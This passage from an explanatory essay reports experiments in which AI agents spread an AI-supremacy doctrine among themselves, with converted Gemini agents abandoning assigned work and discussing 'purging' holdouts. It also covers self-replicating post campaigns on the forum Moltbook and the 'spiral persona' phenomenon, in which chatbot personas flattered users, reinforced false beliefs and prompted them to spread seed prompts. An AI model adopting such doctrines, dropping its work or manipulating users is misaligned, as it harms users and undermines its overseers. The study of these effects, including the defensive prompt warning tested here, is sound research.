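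More capable models often resisted better, but not consistently. In another experiment, six agents shared a programming project, and one tried to convert the rest to the view that AI should dominate humans. This worked on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a mid-sized Qwen model, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 was also immune to the messages that asked for an action, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to them as Haiku 4.5. Resistance therefore depends partly on how developers train a model and on what it is asked to accept.

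Some of the converted agents came closer to cult membership than anyone seen on Moltbook. Gemini agents that accepted AI supremacy stopped their assigned work, wrote the doctrine into their files and discussed "purging" agents that had not joined. Each episode was short, but they show that agents can behave like cult members. They are not evidence that a capable agent will set out to recruit others, because the researchers had written the doctrine into the first agent's instructions.

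Doctrines also changed as agents passed them on. Over several meetings, a message about the rights of AI systems lost its position on rights and became a vaguer promise that agents would treat each other as real. Another message, about American dominance, became a statement that agents depended on a particular type of computer. The most stable messages included an instruction to copy the text word for word. Human religions also use fixed scriptures, but here exact copying means the recruiter doesn't need to argue well.

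Adding a short warning about mind viruses to an agent's prompt stopped nearly all transmission. In tests on Haiku agents with this warning, none of more than 150 new messages spread beyond the first recipient. Some of the warned agents persuaded the carrier to delete the doctrine. One paragraph of advice can therefore greatly protect a weaker agent, at least against doctrines that include explicit instructions to pass them on.

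Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched about 700,000 posts on Moltbook itself, after removing a large spam campaign, and found roughly 2,000 that seemed designed to spread themselves. The most prominent campaign asked agents to post in a particular submolt, save the request in memory and repeat it in all their future posts. Seven accounts with synchronised timing wrote most of the campaign's posts. A few other agents joined in, but activity soon declined when the seven stopped. In the researchers' own copy of such a forum, the rewriting method that had worked for private conversations failed to produce messages that spread well, partly because agents trusted public posts less.

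The experiments mainly compared groups in which every agent ran on the same model, so they do not show whether a strong model would convert a weaker one more often. The researchers call for work on how agents' ability to persuade one another changes as models improve.

### Spiral personas

Some people have become followers of AI personas in a fuller sense than any agent on Moltbook has. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes a pattern found across hundreds or possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. A user announces that ChatGPT has "awakened" as a being with its own name. The persona writes manifestos about consciousness, recursion and "the Spiral", a symbol of AI unity and growth. The user posts these manifestos, and posts about the user's earlier interests gradually disappear. Lopez calls these characters "spiral personas" and their loose shared doctrine Spiralism.

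Many of these users then help spread the personas. They publish "seeds", which are prompts meant to awaken similar personas for other people, and files for recreating a particular persona on another company's model. Some start forums, campaign for AI rights, or post manifestos in the hope that developers will train future models on them. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of this kind.

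This fits most of the definition of cult-like influence. Users stayed committed for weeks or months, recruited others, and gave up time and old interests. Some carried on after moderators removed their posts, though that is not quite the same as defending a belief against evidence. But others left, most often because the persona told too blatant a lie. Each user followed a persona in their own chatbot rather than a single leader, and Lopez was unsure how much of a coherent ideology they shared.

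The resemblance between personas doesn't prove that one converted the others. When Papadopoulos and colleagues asked a model to write self-spreading messages from scratch, 96% mentioned consciousness or persistence and 29% used language about resonance, waves or mirrors. Nearly all the other models they tried showed similar tendencies. Thousands of users could therefore receive much the same revelation independently. Lopez noticed that some users were upset to find their private insights in other people's posts and that they suspected the insights had been stolen.

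Capability doesn't explain the pattern well either. GPT-4o seems to have attracted followers because of how it behaved. Nearly all of Lopez's cases began with that model, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, and members of these communities complained that the more capable GPT-5 was less "emergent". The phenomenon cooled when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025. Some users grieved as if they had lost a friend or lover, and OpenAI brought the model back within days after users campaigned for it.

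Lopez's search can't show how common such attachments are, because it began with people who had posted about them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Neither figure measures how common spiral personas are. Lopez found that psychosis was the exception among users with these personas, and a person can be attached to a chatbot without adopting or spreading any doctrine.

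Flattery is one obvious explanation. Many people blamed a late April 2025 update to GPT-4o that was notorious for excessive agreement. Lopez objects that cases surged at the beginning of April, which better fits an earlier update on March 27. Flattery could still explain the surge, since the March version may also have flattered users. Lopez tells a commenter that many users were motivated partly by an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had encouraged.

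Long conversations and memory probably helped the personas persist. On April 10, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats, and users credited this with strengthening their personas. The change came slightly too late to have started the surge, but it could have sustained it by showing the model earlier conversations, much as Claude Connect may have sustained Eudaemon_0's interest in *ikhlas*.

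Some users may also have been more vulnerable than others. Lopez lists heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or neurodivergence, brain injury and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors. But without a comparison group, we can't easily tell whether these traits make people susceptible or are simply common among those who write about awakened AI on Reddit. Lopez also found successful developers and former sceptics among the users.

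A commenter on Lopez's essay argues that the comparison with parasites leaves out the users' reasons. People who believe that a conscious being is trapped and asking for help may spread its messages out of kindness, even if they are mistaken. Lopez replies that kind motives don't make the relationship harmless, and that most of the personas reinforced false beliefs. A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, examines what the parasite comparison predicts. If the commenter is right, correcting users' beliefs about what the chatbot is should free many of them from the persona's influence, even if the persona stays just as eloquent.
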